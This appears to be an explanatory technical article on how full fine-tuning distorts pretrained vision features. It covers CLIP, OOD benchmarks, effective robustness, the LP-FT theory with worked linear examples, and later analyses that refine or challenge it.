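# How fine-tuning distorts pretrained vision features and narrows what image-text models can recognise

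## Pretrained vision models and the two losses that fine-tuning can cause

A pretrained vision model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of images so that other people can adapt it to narrower tasks with much less data. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on labelled images from the new task, such as satellite photographs sorted by land use. Fine-tuning usually raises accuracy on that task, but it can cause two losses. The model can get worse at the same task when the images come from a different source, and it can get worse at unrelated tasks.

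### The feature extractor and the head

An image classifier of this kind has two parts. The feature extractor is the long stack of layers that turns an image into a vector of numbers, the image's features. The head is the final linear layer, which turns those features into one score per class; the class with the highest score is the prediction. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the whole model as

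$$f(x) = v^\top g_B(x)$$

where $x$ is the image, $B$ stands for the weights of the feature extractor, $g_B(x)$ is the feature vector and $v$ is the head. With ten classes the head holds ten such vectors, one per class, and a class scores highly when the features point in roughly the direction of its vector.

Pretraining supplies the feature extractor. A new task needs a new head, since any old head scores the wrong classes, and the user has to decide how much of the network to train along with it. In linear probing, the feature extractor stays frozen and only the head learns. This amounts to logistic regression on a fixed table of features, so it is fast and takes little compute. In full fine-tuning, gradient descent updates the head and every layer of the feature extractor together. The feature extractor starts from its pretrained weights, while the head usually starts from random ones.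 A linear probe can only reweight the features that pretraining produced, so if those features do not separate wheat from barley, the probe cannot either. Full fine-tuning can change the features until they separate the two.

In-distribution (ID) test data come from the same source as the fine-tuning data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) test data are for the same task but use images from a different source, such as sketches instead of photographs.

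### How CLIP classifies images with text

Much of the research on the losses that fine-tuning can cause uses CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, and both output vectors of the same length, called embeddings. OpenAI trained the two networks on 400 million images from the web and their captions.

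A training step takes a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs. The encoders turn the $N$ images and the $N$ captions into embeddings, and the training code computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) Of the $N \times N$ similarities, $N$ belong to true pairs and the rest to mismatches. For image $i$ the loss is

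$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply small differences count. A matching term compares each caption with all the images. Lowering the loss pulls true pairs together and pushes mismatches apart. No one has to assign images to a fixed list of classes, because the captions do that work.

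After this training, CLIP can classify images into categories for which it has had no labelled examples. The user puts each class name into a short caption, embeds the captions and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. Suppose the image is a photograph of a lemon and the user offers three names. The similarities below are made up. The temperature is 0.01, so each similarity is multiplied by 100 before the exponentials.

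| Caption | Cosine similarity | Divided by temperature | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a lemon | 0.29 | 29 | 98.2% |
| a photo of a tennis ball | 0.25 | 25 | 1.8% |
| a photo of a school bus | 0.18 | 18 | under 0.01% |

The three caption embeddings, set side by side, form a matrix that multiplies the image's features to give three scores. This matrix, called a zero-shot classifier, is a head made without training images. Switching to a new task means typing different class names. The matrix can also replace random numbers as the starting head for a linear probe or for full fine-tuning.

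CLIP does poorly on some kinds of images, which is one reason to fine-tune it. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) give satellite and medical imagery as examples in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*.

### The same task on shifted data, and different tasks

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet, the standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Full fine-tuning raised the model's ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2%, but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings of the same classes, from 60.9% to 57.9%. Its average accuracy over five shifted versions of ImageNet fell from 73.4% to 68.6%, a drop of 4.8 percentage points (pp).

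This first loss is the drop in accuracy from the pretrained model to the fine-tuned model on the same sketches. It is different from the gap between ID and OOD accuracy, which existed before fine-tuning. The zero-shot model was already almost 16 pp less accurate on sketches than on photographs. A pretrained model without a text encoder has no zero-shot classifier, so the natural baseline is a linear probe on its frozen features. Kumar and colleagues attribute the loss to feature distortion, in which fine-tuning changes features along the directions present in the training data and leaves the others unchanged.

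If CLIP is fine-tuned on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten land-use classes, and then tested on German traffic signs, the test images belong to new classes rather than being shifted versions of the old ones. The fine-tuned head has outputs only for the ten land-use classes, so the tester has to attach another head to the altered feature extractor, and the choice of head affects the measured accuracy.

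One option is to go back to text embeddings. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) fully fine-tuned a small CLIP model on 1,600 EuroSAT images and reached 97.2% accuracy on EuroSAT. The model's zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of everyday objects and animals, fell from 61.3% to roughly 25%. It therefore kept 41.2% of its original accuracy, a percentage called its zero-shot retention.

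The other option is to train a fresh linear probe on the new task. Mukhoti and colleagues call a fall in the probe's accuracy "concept forgetting". They prefer this test because fine-tuning the image encoder alone can move its features out of alignment with the text embeddings, and zero-shot accuracy then collapses even where the features still separate the classes well. When they fine-tuned on EuroSAT with six methods, probe accuracy fell for every method on each of the eight other datasets they tracked, including one of traffic signs, except for one method on a dataset of textures. The damage in their experiments therefore went beyond misalignment with the text embeddings.

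How much each loss matters depends on the use. An agency that only wants land-use maps can ignore lost accuracy on traffic signs, but it should worry about satellite images from a continent missing from its training data. Someone who wants to add satellite skills to a general model, and medical ones next year, should worry more about losing the model's other abilities. The fall in OOD accuracy motivates *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), and the forgetting of pretrained knowledge motivates *MERGETUNE* (2026).

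### The test sets

The same dataset can measure either loss. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet and used ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, to measure the first loss. Xia used ImageNet-R to measure the second, after fine-tuning on satellite images and on pets. The table gives each dataset's usual role.

| Test set | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 new photographs, collected by ImageNet's original procedure | OOD for ImageNet |
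| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes | OOD for ImageNet |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes that an older network got wrong | OOD for ImageNet |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches of ImageNet classes | OOD for ImageNet |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes; 113 classes overlap with ImageNet | OOD for ImageNet |
| CIFAR-10 to STL | Ten classes such as dog and airplane in CIFAR-10; STL has nine of them | CIFAR-10 is ID, STL is OOD |
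| Living-17 | 17 animal categories, with different subtypes in training and test | Black and sloth bears are ID, brown and polar bears OOD |
| DomainNet | Everyday categories in several visual styles | Sketches are ID; photographs, clip art and paintings are OOD |
| FMoW | Satellite images in 62 categories of land and building use | North America is ID, Africa and Europe are OOD |
| EuroSAT | About 25,000 satellite images in 10 land-use classes | Fine-tuning task, or other task |
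| SVHN | 99,289 photographs of house numbers, 10 digits | Fine-tuning task, or other task |
| GTSRB | 39,270 images of German traffic signs, 43 classes | Fine-tuning task, or other task |

The five ImageNet variants differ widely in how far they depart from ImageNet, and ImageNet-V2 departs the least. To build it, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, returned to Flickr, took pictures from about the same years and repeated the original labelling process. Accuracy still dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points across the models they tested. They attributed the drop to slightly harder images, and recovered nearly the original scores by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

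ImageNet-R departs much further from ImageNet. ImageNet's annotators were told to accept only photographs, and Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, deliberately collected the non-photographic renditions this rule had excluded. ResNet-50, a standard network, misclassified 7.9% of ordinary images from the dataset's 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. Crowd workers supplied ObjectNet's images under controls on background, rotation and viewpoint, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021).

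ImageNet-A scores need more careful interpretation, because a low score partly reflects a model's resemblance to ResNet-50. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected ordinary photographs and removed every one that their ResNet-50 models classified correctly. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained, and the team picked 80 of those by hand. They estimate that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly.

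### Effective robustness

Raw out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy can be a misleading measure of robustness, because a model that is more accurate on ordinary images tends to be more accurate on shifted ones too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one percentage point higher on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the two tests, compared with 5 for the first.

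Their remedy was to plot many models trained only on ImageNet, 78 of them, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other. The points lie close to a line, and the line gives the OOD accuracy to expect at any ID accuracy. Effective robustness is the height of a model above it:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f))$$

where $\beta$ is the expected value that the line gives. An ordinary ImageNet model has a $\rho$ of about zero.

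ImageNet-V2 shows why the distinction matters for fine-tuning. Recht and colleagues fitted a line on which V2 accuracy is 1.11 times ImageNet accuracy, minus 20.2 pp. For the zero-shot CLIP model of Wortsman and colleagues, which scored 76.6% on ImageNet, the line predicts 64.8% on V2. The model scored 70.5%, so its effective robustness is 5.7 pp. After full fine-tuning, the line predicts 75.5% and the model scored 76.8%, which leaves 1.3 pp. Fine-tuning raised V2 accuracy by 6.3 pp but removed most of the model's effective robustness. These figures are rough because the fine-tuned model is slightly more accurate on ImageNet than any model used to fit the line, and because Taori and colleagues fit their own line after a logit transformation, $\log(p/(1-p))$, so that line curves near 100% accuracy.

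The measure has other limits. A change to a model can raise $\rho$ while lowering both accuracies, so Taori and colleagues also report the plain change in OOD accuracy. No single line fits the results on ImageNet-A, because the dataset's filtering bends the trend at ResNet-50's accuracy. Effective robustness also concerns only the first loss, so it doesn't measure whether a model fine-tuned on ImageNet can still tell traffic signs apart.

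### Why full fine-tuning became the default

Before 2022, the case for full fine-tuning rested on strong evidence of better ID accuracy. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) adapted 16 ImageNet networks to 12 other datasets, using both logistic regression on frozen features and full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning was more accurate in 179 of the 192 combinations. Averaged over the networks, it was significantly better on every dataset except Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. The gains were substantial even on a flower dataset with only 2,040 training images. The gap can also be large for CLIP. In Xia's EuroSAT experiments, a linear probe reached 85.1%, 12 pp below full fine-tuning.

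All 192 of those comparisons used test images from the same dataset as the training images. Researchers continued to use linear probing mostly to inspect what a network's features contain. Kumar and colleagues note that even researchers who tested on shifted data usually fine-tuned every layer first.

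## Why training the head and the features together can distort the features

Linear probing leaves the feature extractor unchanged, so if full fine-tuning does worse than linear probing on shifted data, the cause must be how the features change while the head is learning. Kumar and colleagues worked this out for the simplest network that has a separate feature extractor and head. Their remedy is LP-FT, which starts with linear probing and then fine-tunes the whole network from the head that probing found. Later theorists have kept the core of the argument, but they disagree with Kumar and colleagues about how well LP-FT protects features that were imperfect to begin with.

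### A network with two linear layers

In this network the feature extractor is a matrix $B$ with $k$ rows and $d$ columns. It turns an input of $d$ numbers into $k$ features, and the head $v$ turns the features into one number:

$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

The task is regression, so that number is the prediction itself, not a class score. Some ideal head $v_\star$ and ideal feature extractor $B_\star$ give the right answer for every input, ID or OOD, and $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$ is the vector of true weights. A single layer with weights $B^\top v$ would make the same predictions as the two layers, but it would train differently, and the argument depends on how the two layers train together.

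Training minimises the squared error on the training examples,

$$\widehat L(v,B) = \sum_i r_i^2, \qquad r_i = v^\top B x_i - y_i$$

by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps. The training inputs span a subspace $S$, meaning all the directions that one can build by scaling and adding them. $S$ has $m$ dimensions, fewer than $d$, so some directions are perpendicular to every training input. Very roughly, $S$ holds the kinds of variation that occur in the training photographs, and the perpendicular directions hold variation that turns up only in, say, sketches.

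The gradient of the loss with respect to the feature extractor is

$$\nabla_B \widehat L = 2\sum_i r_i\, v\, x_i^\top$$

For any direction $u$ perpendicular to $S$, multiplying the gradient by $u$ gives $2\sum_i r_i\, v\,(x_i \cdot u)$, which is zero because every $x_i \cdot u$ is zero. The features of $u$, $Bu$, therefore keep their pretrained values however long training runs. Features along $S$ can keep changing until the errors are gone, and this uneven change is feature distortion.

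It would do no harm if each part of the input space had its own head. There is only one head, however, and it moves too. Its gradient is $2\sum_i r_i B x_i$, which contains the same errors $r_i$. The time derivatives of $vv^\top$ and $BB^\top$ both work out to $-2\sum_i r_i (B x_i v^\top + v x_i^\top B^\top)$, so the difference between the two matrices never changes:

$$v v^\top - B B^\top = v_0 v_0^\top - B_0 B_0^\top$$

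Here $v_0$ and $B_0$ are the starting values. This is the balancedness invariant, which earlier work on linear networks had established. If the head starts near zero and has to grow, the features must grow with it, and they can grow only along $S$.

### An example with one feature

Suppose each input has two numbers and the network computes a single feature. The pretrained extractor $B_0$ and the true weights are both $(0.6, 0.8)$, so the pretrained feature is perfect. The training set is the single input $(1, 0)$ with target 0.6. The OOD test input is $(0, 1)$ with target 0.8.

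Linear probing has to solve $0.6v = 0.6$. It finds $v = 1$ and predicts 0.8 on the test input, which is correct.

Here, full fine-tuning starts from $v = 0$. The extractor's second weight stays at 0.8 because the training input has a zero in that position. For the first weight, $b_1$, the invariant is $b_1^2 - v^2 = 0.36$, and training ends when $b_1 v = 0.6$. Together these give $v^4 + 0.36v^2 - 0.36 = 0$, so $v \approx 0.668$ and $b_1 \approx 0.898$. The training error is zero, as it was for linear probing, but the network predicts $0.8 \times 0.668 \approx 0.53$ on $(0, 1)$.

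| Head $v$ | First weight $b_1$ | Prediction on (1, 0), target 0.6 | Prediction on (0, 1), true answer 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.632 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.721 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.849 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 0.668 (end) | 0.898 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 1 (never reached) | 1.166 | 1.17 | 0.80 |

Stopping training early does not help, because the head rises steadily from 0 to 0.668. The prediction on the test input is therefore best at the end of training, when it is still wrong by a third. As the last row of the table shows, a head of 1 would get the test input right, but the first weight would then be 1.166 and the network would predict almost double the training target.

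A different starting head can produce a different error. From $v = 2$, training settles at $v \approx 1.93$ and the prediction on $(0, 1)$ is about 1.55, when the correct value is 0.8. LP-FT starts fine-tuning from $v = 1$, the head that linear probing finds. The training error there is zero, so the gradient is zero, the parameters don't change, and the prediction stays at 0.8 however long training continues.

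Replacing the head afterwards would not undo the distortion. After full fine-tuning the extractor is $(0.898, 0.8)$, and no multiple of that equals $(0.6, 0.8)$. Even when trained on both inputs, the best new head is about 0.81, which predicts 0.73 and 0.65 instead of the correct 0.6 and 0.8. The same mechanism could therefore in principle lower the accuracy of a fresh linear probe, which Mukhoti and colleagues use to measure forgetting of other tasks. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues covers only OOD error on the fine-tuning task.

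### The lower bound on OOD error

The theorem covers networks of any size with $1 \le m < d - k$. The example above is too small to qualify, since there $m$ and $d - k$ are both 1. The rows of $B_0$ and of $B_\star$ must have unit length and be perpendicular to one another. Write $R_0$ for the $k$-dimensional space that the rows of $B_0$ span, and $S^\perp$ for all the directions perpendicular to the training data. If $\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp) > 0$, then at every moment $t$ of full fine-tuning

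$$\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{ood}}(t)} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\;\varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{ood}}$ is the mean squared error on OOD data.

The head alignment error $\varphi$ measures how badly the starting head fits, with $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$. A head of zeros has $\varphi = \lVert v_\star\rVert^2$. A random Gaussian head is also very likely to have a substantial $\varphi$, whatever its variance, because $v_0^\top v_\star$ is unlikely to be close to $\pm v_\star^\top v_\star$. Because the formula compares squares, $\varphi$ is zero for both the ideal head $v_\star$ and its negative $-v_\star$. The bound gives no information in either case, but the reversed head is a very bad start. In the example, training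 from $v = -1$ ends with a prediction of $-0.8$ on the test input.

The angle $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between $R_0$ and $S^\perp$. Its cosine is the shortest length that results from projecting a unit vector in $R_0$ onto $S^\perp$. In the example, $R_0$ is the line through $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $S^\perp$ is the vertical axis, so the cosine is 0.8. A cosine of zero means that the extractor uses at least one direction that lies entirely in the span of the training data. With a single feature, fine-tuning would then only rescale the extractor, which does not distort it.

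The feature error $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the distance between $B_0$ and $B_\star$ after the rotation that brings them closest together. Rotations don't count as errors because rotating the features and the head together leaves every prediction unchanged. $\epsilon$ enters the minimum error with a minus sign, even though worse features would be expected to raise that minimum, because the proof has to allow for the possibility that fine-tuning happens to cancel the pretraining error. Kumar and colleagues consider this unlikely but could not rule it out.

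$\Sigma$ is the second moment of the OOD inputs, the average of $xx^\top$. Its smallest eigenvalue, $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$, is the average squared size of OOD inputs along the direction where this average is smallest. If all OOD inputs lay in $S$, this eigenvalue would be zero and the bound would vanish. The theorem therefore concerns large shifts, in which test data contain directions that training data lacked.

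The proof drops constant factors, so the formula is a better guide to how the error scales than to its exact value. For the small example, with $\Sigma$ as the identity, it gives 0.2, while the actual error is 0.27. The bound shrinks quickly in larger networks. Kumar and colleagues suggest $d = 10{,}000$, $k = 100$ and $m = 5{,}000$ as realistic proportions. For a random subspace $S$ of that size the cosine is about 0.6, and with $\varphi$ and $\lVert w_\star\rVert$ both equal to 1 the first term is about 0.015. Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1. The lower bound is therefore small at these sizes, though the true error may be much larger, and the theorem guarantees nothing unless the pretrained features are within about 0.015 of perfect. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that the smallest principal angle could replace the largest, which would strengthen the result from an error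 in some directions outside $S$ to an error in all of them.

### Why the bound holds

The proof starts by supposing that the fine-tuned network has a low OOD error at some moment. Its features outside $S$ are still the pretrained ones, which are close to ideal, so good predictions there would require the head to be close to the ideal head $v_\star$. The condition on the angle ensures that inputs outside $S$ can produce every possible combination of the $k$ features, so any error in the head would cause prediction errors on some of those inputs.

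Now multiply the balancedness invariant by $v_\star$ on both sides:

$$(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - \lVert B_0^\top v_\star\rVert^2 = (v_t^\top v_\star)^2 - \lVert B_t^\top v_\star\rVert^2$$

If the current head $v_t$ is close to $v_\star$ and the network predicts well everywhere, then $B_t^\top v_\star$ is close to the true weights $w_\star$. The same is true of $B_0^\top v_\star$, because the pretrained features were good. The two terms containing $B$ therefore nearly cancel, leaving $(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 \approx (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2$, so $\varphi$ was close to zero from the start. It follows that if $\varphi$ starts large, the network can never reach a low OOD error, no matter when training stops. The last row of the table gives an example, where the head that would correct the prediction on the test input makes the prediction on the training input wrong.

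### What linear probing gives up, and the case for LP-FT

Kumar and colleagues also bound the OOD error of linear probing from above. The bound is proportional to the feature error $\epsilon$, so linear probing's error falls to zero as pretraining improves, while the error of full fine-tuning does not. The ratio of linear probing's OOD error to that of full fine-tuning therefore tends to zero as $B_0$ approaches $B_\star$. This result needs somewhat stronger assumptions than the main theorem. The ID data must lie in a subspace $S$ of dimension $m$, with $k < m < d - k$, and neither $S$ nor $S^\perp$ may be at a right angle to any direction that the ideal extractor uses.

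On ID data, by contrast, full fine-tuning reaches zero error and linear probing does not if the true weights lie outside $R_0$, so that no head on the frozen features is exactly right. This holds with probability 1 over the training sample, under a similar condition on angles and if fine-tuning converges to a local minimum. For a two-layer linear network under this loss, every local minimum is a global minimum, and the network has enough freedom to fit all $m$ training directions, whereas a probe has only $k$ parameters to adjust.

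A slightly larger example shows both effects. Each input has four numbers, the pretrained extractor is $(0.48, 0.36, 0.8, 0)$, and the true weights are $(0.36, 0.48, 0.8, 0)$. The extractor therefore has the first two weights swapped and the third correct. The training inputs are the first two coordinate directions, and the OOD test input is the third. The dimensions now satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

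| Method | Final head $v$ | First direction, target 0.36 | Second direction, target 0.48 | Third direction (OOD), true answer 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning from $v = 0$ | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| LP-FT | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.78 |

A single head can only scale the first two predictions up or down together, so linear probing cannot correct their order. Full fine-tuning corrects the order but loses the third direction. LP-FT corrects it with almost no loss in that direction, because its head starts at 0.96 and has very little left to learn. The bound is also much weaker here because the features are imperfect. With $\epsilon$ at 0.17, the guaranteed error drops from 0.2 to 0.03, although the actual error of full fine-tuning is still 0.27.

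These numbers favour LP-FT because the pretrained weight on the OOD direction was already correct. Kumar and colleagues' general proof that LP-FT has zero OOD error at all times covers only perfect pretrained features. In that case linear probing alone finds the ideal head, so the gradient is zero and the second stage changes nothing. They call it a first-cut result. They have no upper bound on LP-FT's error for imperfect features, the only case in which the second stage would be useful. The argument for that case is an inference from the formula: probing makes $\varphi$ small, and a small $\varphi$ removes the reason for full fine-tuning to fail.

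It is also uncertain how much of this carries over to real vision models. The theory covers linear networks with squared loss and a single output, and it assumes that the training data are confined to a subspace. Taken literally, that last assumption fails for ImageNet. A 224 by 224 colour image is a list of 150,528 numbers, and more than a million training images can easily span all of those dimensions, which leaves no perpendicular directions. Kumar and colleagues suggest a looser reading in which $d$ is the number of weights in the network, but they leave its proof to future work. In deep networks, fine-tuning does change the features of OOD images, only somewhat less than those of ID images, so the strict division into directions that change and directions that do not is an idealisation.

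### The error that remains after probing

In the linear theory a good enough probe leaves no error behind, and so nothing for fine-tuning to act on. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, dispute this for real classifiers. They write one training step's change in the features $z$ of an image $j$ as

$$z^{(j)}_{t+1} - z^{(j)}_t \approx \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_n \kappa^{(j,n)}\,\big(\nabla_z q^{(n)}\big)^\top\big(e_{y_n} - p^{(n)}\big)$$

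where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $N$ the number of training images. The matrix $\kappa^{(j,n)}$ describes how strongly a step on image $n$ affects the features of image $j$. The middle factor depends on the head and sets the direction of the change; for a linear head it is simply the head's weights. In the last factor, $p^{(n)}$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_{y_n}$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Ren and colleagues call this remaining error the energy of the update.

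They use this to show that the features move, on average, at most a constant times the average energy at the start of fine-tuning. They describe the bound as loose. The constant depends on the number of training steps and the size of the head, and the proof assumes that $\kappa$ barely changes and that errors only shrink. The bound still makes the role of probing precise, since a longer probe means less initial energy and less change in the features.

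But the energy never reaches zero. A softmax probability cannot equal 1, so some error remains even at 100% training accuracy, and a linear head on frozen features often stays far below 100%. On Flowers, with features learned from ImageNet without labels, probing stalled at 60% training accuracy. In such cases, the features can still change substantially during fine-tuning, even after a full probe.

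Ren and colleagues also don't assume that the pretrained features are perfect, so they don't aim to keep them unchanged. They again use a linear model, treat its gradients as fixed at their starting values, and vary the starting predictions from fully correct towards zero. The closer the predictions start to zero, the further the features move. When they start close to correct, the features mostly stretch along their original direction. The features' overlap with the pretrained ones peaks when the starting predictions are half of the targets, and below that the features turn away from their original direction. Ren and colleagues consider a mild stretch desirable in most cases, because it separates classes without rearranging them, and they recommend stopping the probe before it has converged.

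A small experiment with handwritten digits used seven copies of a network, each given a different amount of probing and then fine-tuned. Heads and feature extractors were then swapped among the copies. Extractors from copies with little or no probing worked poorly with the other copies' heads, while heads from copies with longer probing were largely interchangeable. This is direct evidence that fine-tuning with a barely trained head pushes the features into an arrangement specific to that copy.

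Their accuracy results favour an intermediate amount of probing, though the margin varies widely. With the ImageNet features just mentioned, test accuracy on Flowers was 77.0% with no probing, 84.9% after 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and 86.8% at the best length. When the features came from the much smaller CIFAR-10, 200 epochs of probing lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 44.0%, while the best length raised it to 63.7%. On CIFAR-100, with the ImageNet features, the best length improved on 200 epochs by less than 0.1 pp. Ren and colleagues chose the best length on validation data from a range that included both extremes, so it was unlikely to do much worse than either. Because their test images came from the same datasets, the results support stopping the probe early for ID accuracy but don't show whether doing so lowers accuracy on shifted data.

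If a fully trained probe leaves too little energy, label smoothing can increase it. The probe is trained on softened targets, for example 90% on the right class with the remainder spread evenly, before fine-tuning on the ordinary labels. If a linear probe leaves too much energy, a two-layer head can leave less because it can reach a higher training accuracy. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same decomposition and makes the same criticism of LP-FT, that it may allow too little feature adaptation when the old and new tasks differ substantially.

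### The size of the head

The squared loss of the 2022 theory also simplifies the problem by fixing the right size for the head, because it penalises predictions that overshoot the target as much as those that fall short. Classifiers normally train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the right class's probability, which keeps falling as a correct prediction becomes more extreme. Lengthening the head's vectors is the easiest way to make a probe's predictions more extreme. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found that the head's norm (its overall size) grew during all kinds of training, most of all during linear probing.

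They analysed the consequence with the neural tangent kernel, a method that replaces a network by its first-order approximation around the starting weights. Let $V_0$ be the head when fine-tuning begins, $\phi(x)$ the features, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\delta_i$ the remaining error on example $i$. To first order,

$$\Delta\phi(x) = \eta\sum_i \Theta^{\phi}(x,x_i)\,V_0^\top\delta_i, \qquad \Delta f(x) = \eta\sum_i \big(P(x,x_i) + F(x,x_i)\big)\,\delta_i$$

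$\Theta^\phi$ is the kernel of the feature extractor alone. $P$ comes from updating the head and depends only on the pretrained features. $F = V_0\,\Theta^\phi\,V_0^\top$ comes from updating the features and contains the head, $V_0$, twice. So if the head's weights double, a given step moves the features twice as far, and that movement changes the class scores four times as much. Changing the scores by a fixed amount through the features then takes half as much feature movement.

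The size of the head gives a second reason why LP-FT preserves features. In the 2022 account, the probe helps because it leaves little error. Tomihari and Sato keep that effect, since $\delta_i$ appears in both formulas. They also recover, as a special case, the result that features outside the span of the training data do not change in a linear network. A larger head also makes the predicted probabilities overconfident, but dividing all class scores by a constant afterwards can correct this.

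The reduction in feature movement is only relative, however, because at a fixed learning rate and number of steps, the formula gives more feature movement for a larger head. Tomihari and Sato point out that people usually run the second stage of LP-FT at a lower learning rate. The approximation also fails when the head starts at zero, which is where the 2022 theory is strongest. The formula for $\Delta\phi$ then gives no feature change, whereas the exact solution of the one-feature example moves $b_1$ from 0.6 to 0.9. The first-order approximation misses this change because it holds the head at its starting value, and the distortion comes from the head's growth. Tomihari and Sato's experiments were on language tasks, and the probes that Kumar and colleagues trained on images had a penalty on head size, so it is unclear how much of LP-FT's success in vision depends on head size.

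### Pretrained features that lack something

Both kernel analyses describe how far the pretrained features move, but neither describes a network that learns a new feature. Learning new features is often the reason for fine-tuning the whole network, and two analyses from 2026 describe networks that do this.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, note that the earlier theories mostly use dense linear networks with one output, which reach the same kind of solution whether or not they learn features. They use diagonal linear networks instead, in which each input coordinate has its own hidden weight and its own output weight. When many solutions fit the fine-tuning data, training selects the one with the lowest total penalty over coordinates. For small weights the penalty on a weight $\beta_d$ is about $\beta_d^2 / (2s_d)$,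 with

$$s_d = 2c(1+\lambda)\Big(1+\sqrt{1+(\hat\beta_d/c)^2}\Big) + \gamma^2$$

where $\hat\beta_d$ is the weight that pretraining gave to the coordinate, $c$ and $\lambda$ describe the size and balance of the two layers before pretraining, and $\gamma$ is the size of the new head. A coordinate that mattered in pretraining has a large $\hat\beta_d$, hence a large $s_d$ and a low penalty, so fine-tuning tends to reuse it. If $\gamma$ is very large it swamps the other term. All coordinates then cost the same, and the advantage of pretraining disappears.

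In this model a larger starting head is harmful, whereas Tomihari and Sato found a benefit. But their head has grown by learning the task, while $\gamma$ is the size of a head that has learned nothing. Anguita and colleagues find that small initial weights in the earlier layers give the best balance between reusing and refining features. Whoever pretrains the model makes that choice; a person who downloads it controls only $\gamma$. Anguita and colleagues measure error on new data from the fine-tuning task, without a distribution shift.

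*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) challenges LP-FT most directly. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so these networks are nonlinear. In the paper's setting, the function to be learned is the sum of $m+1$ such units, where $m$ counts features, not training dimensions. Pretraining has found $m$ of them exactly, and the network has one spare unit to learn the last. This spare unit is small and points in a random direction.

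Linear probing cannot find the right head in this situation, even with unlimited data. The ideal output weight for every unit is 1, but while one unit is missing, the probe gives the others different weights to make up for its contribution. For 20 pretrained features at right angles to one another, each weight comes out about 4% too high. Once full fine-tuning begins and the spare unit starts to learn, those weights have to come back down, and the pretrained features shift along with them. The authors write that LP-FT "only delays feature distortion".

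They confirmed this in a simulation with 20 pretrained features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples. LP-FT did well in the first epochs but then deteriorated, and it ended with about as much distortion as full fine-tuning. They measured distortion as the error on the pretraining task after fitting a new head. This is close to the test for concept forgetting, so the simulation is more relevant to the loss of other abilities than to OOD accuracy. They also trained until the training error was almost zero. Kumar and colleagues, who measured far smaller feature changes under LP-FT in deep networks, instead stopped training according to validation accuracy. LP-FT may work partly because its second stage is short.

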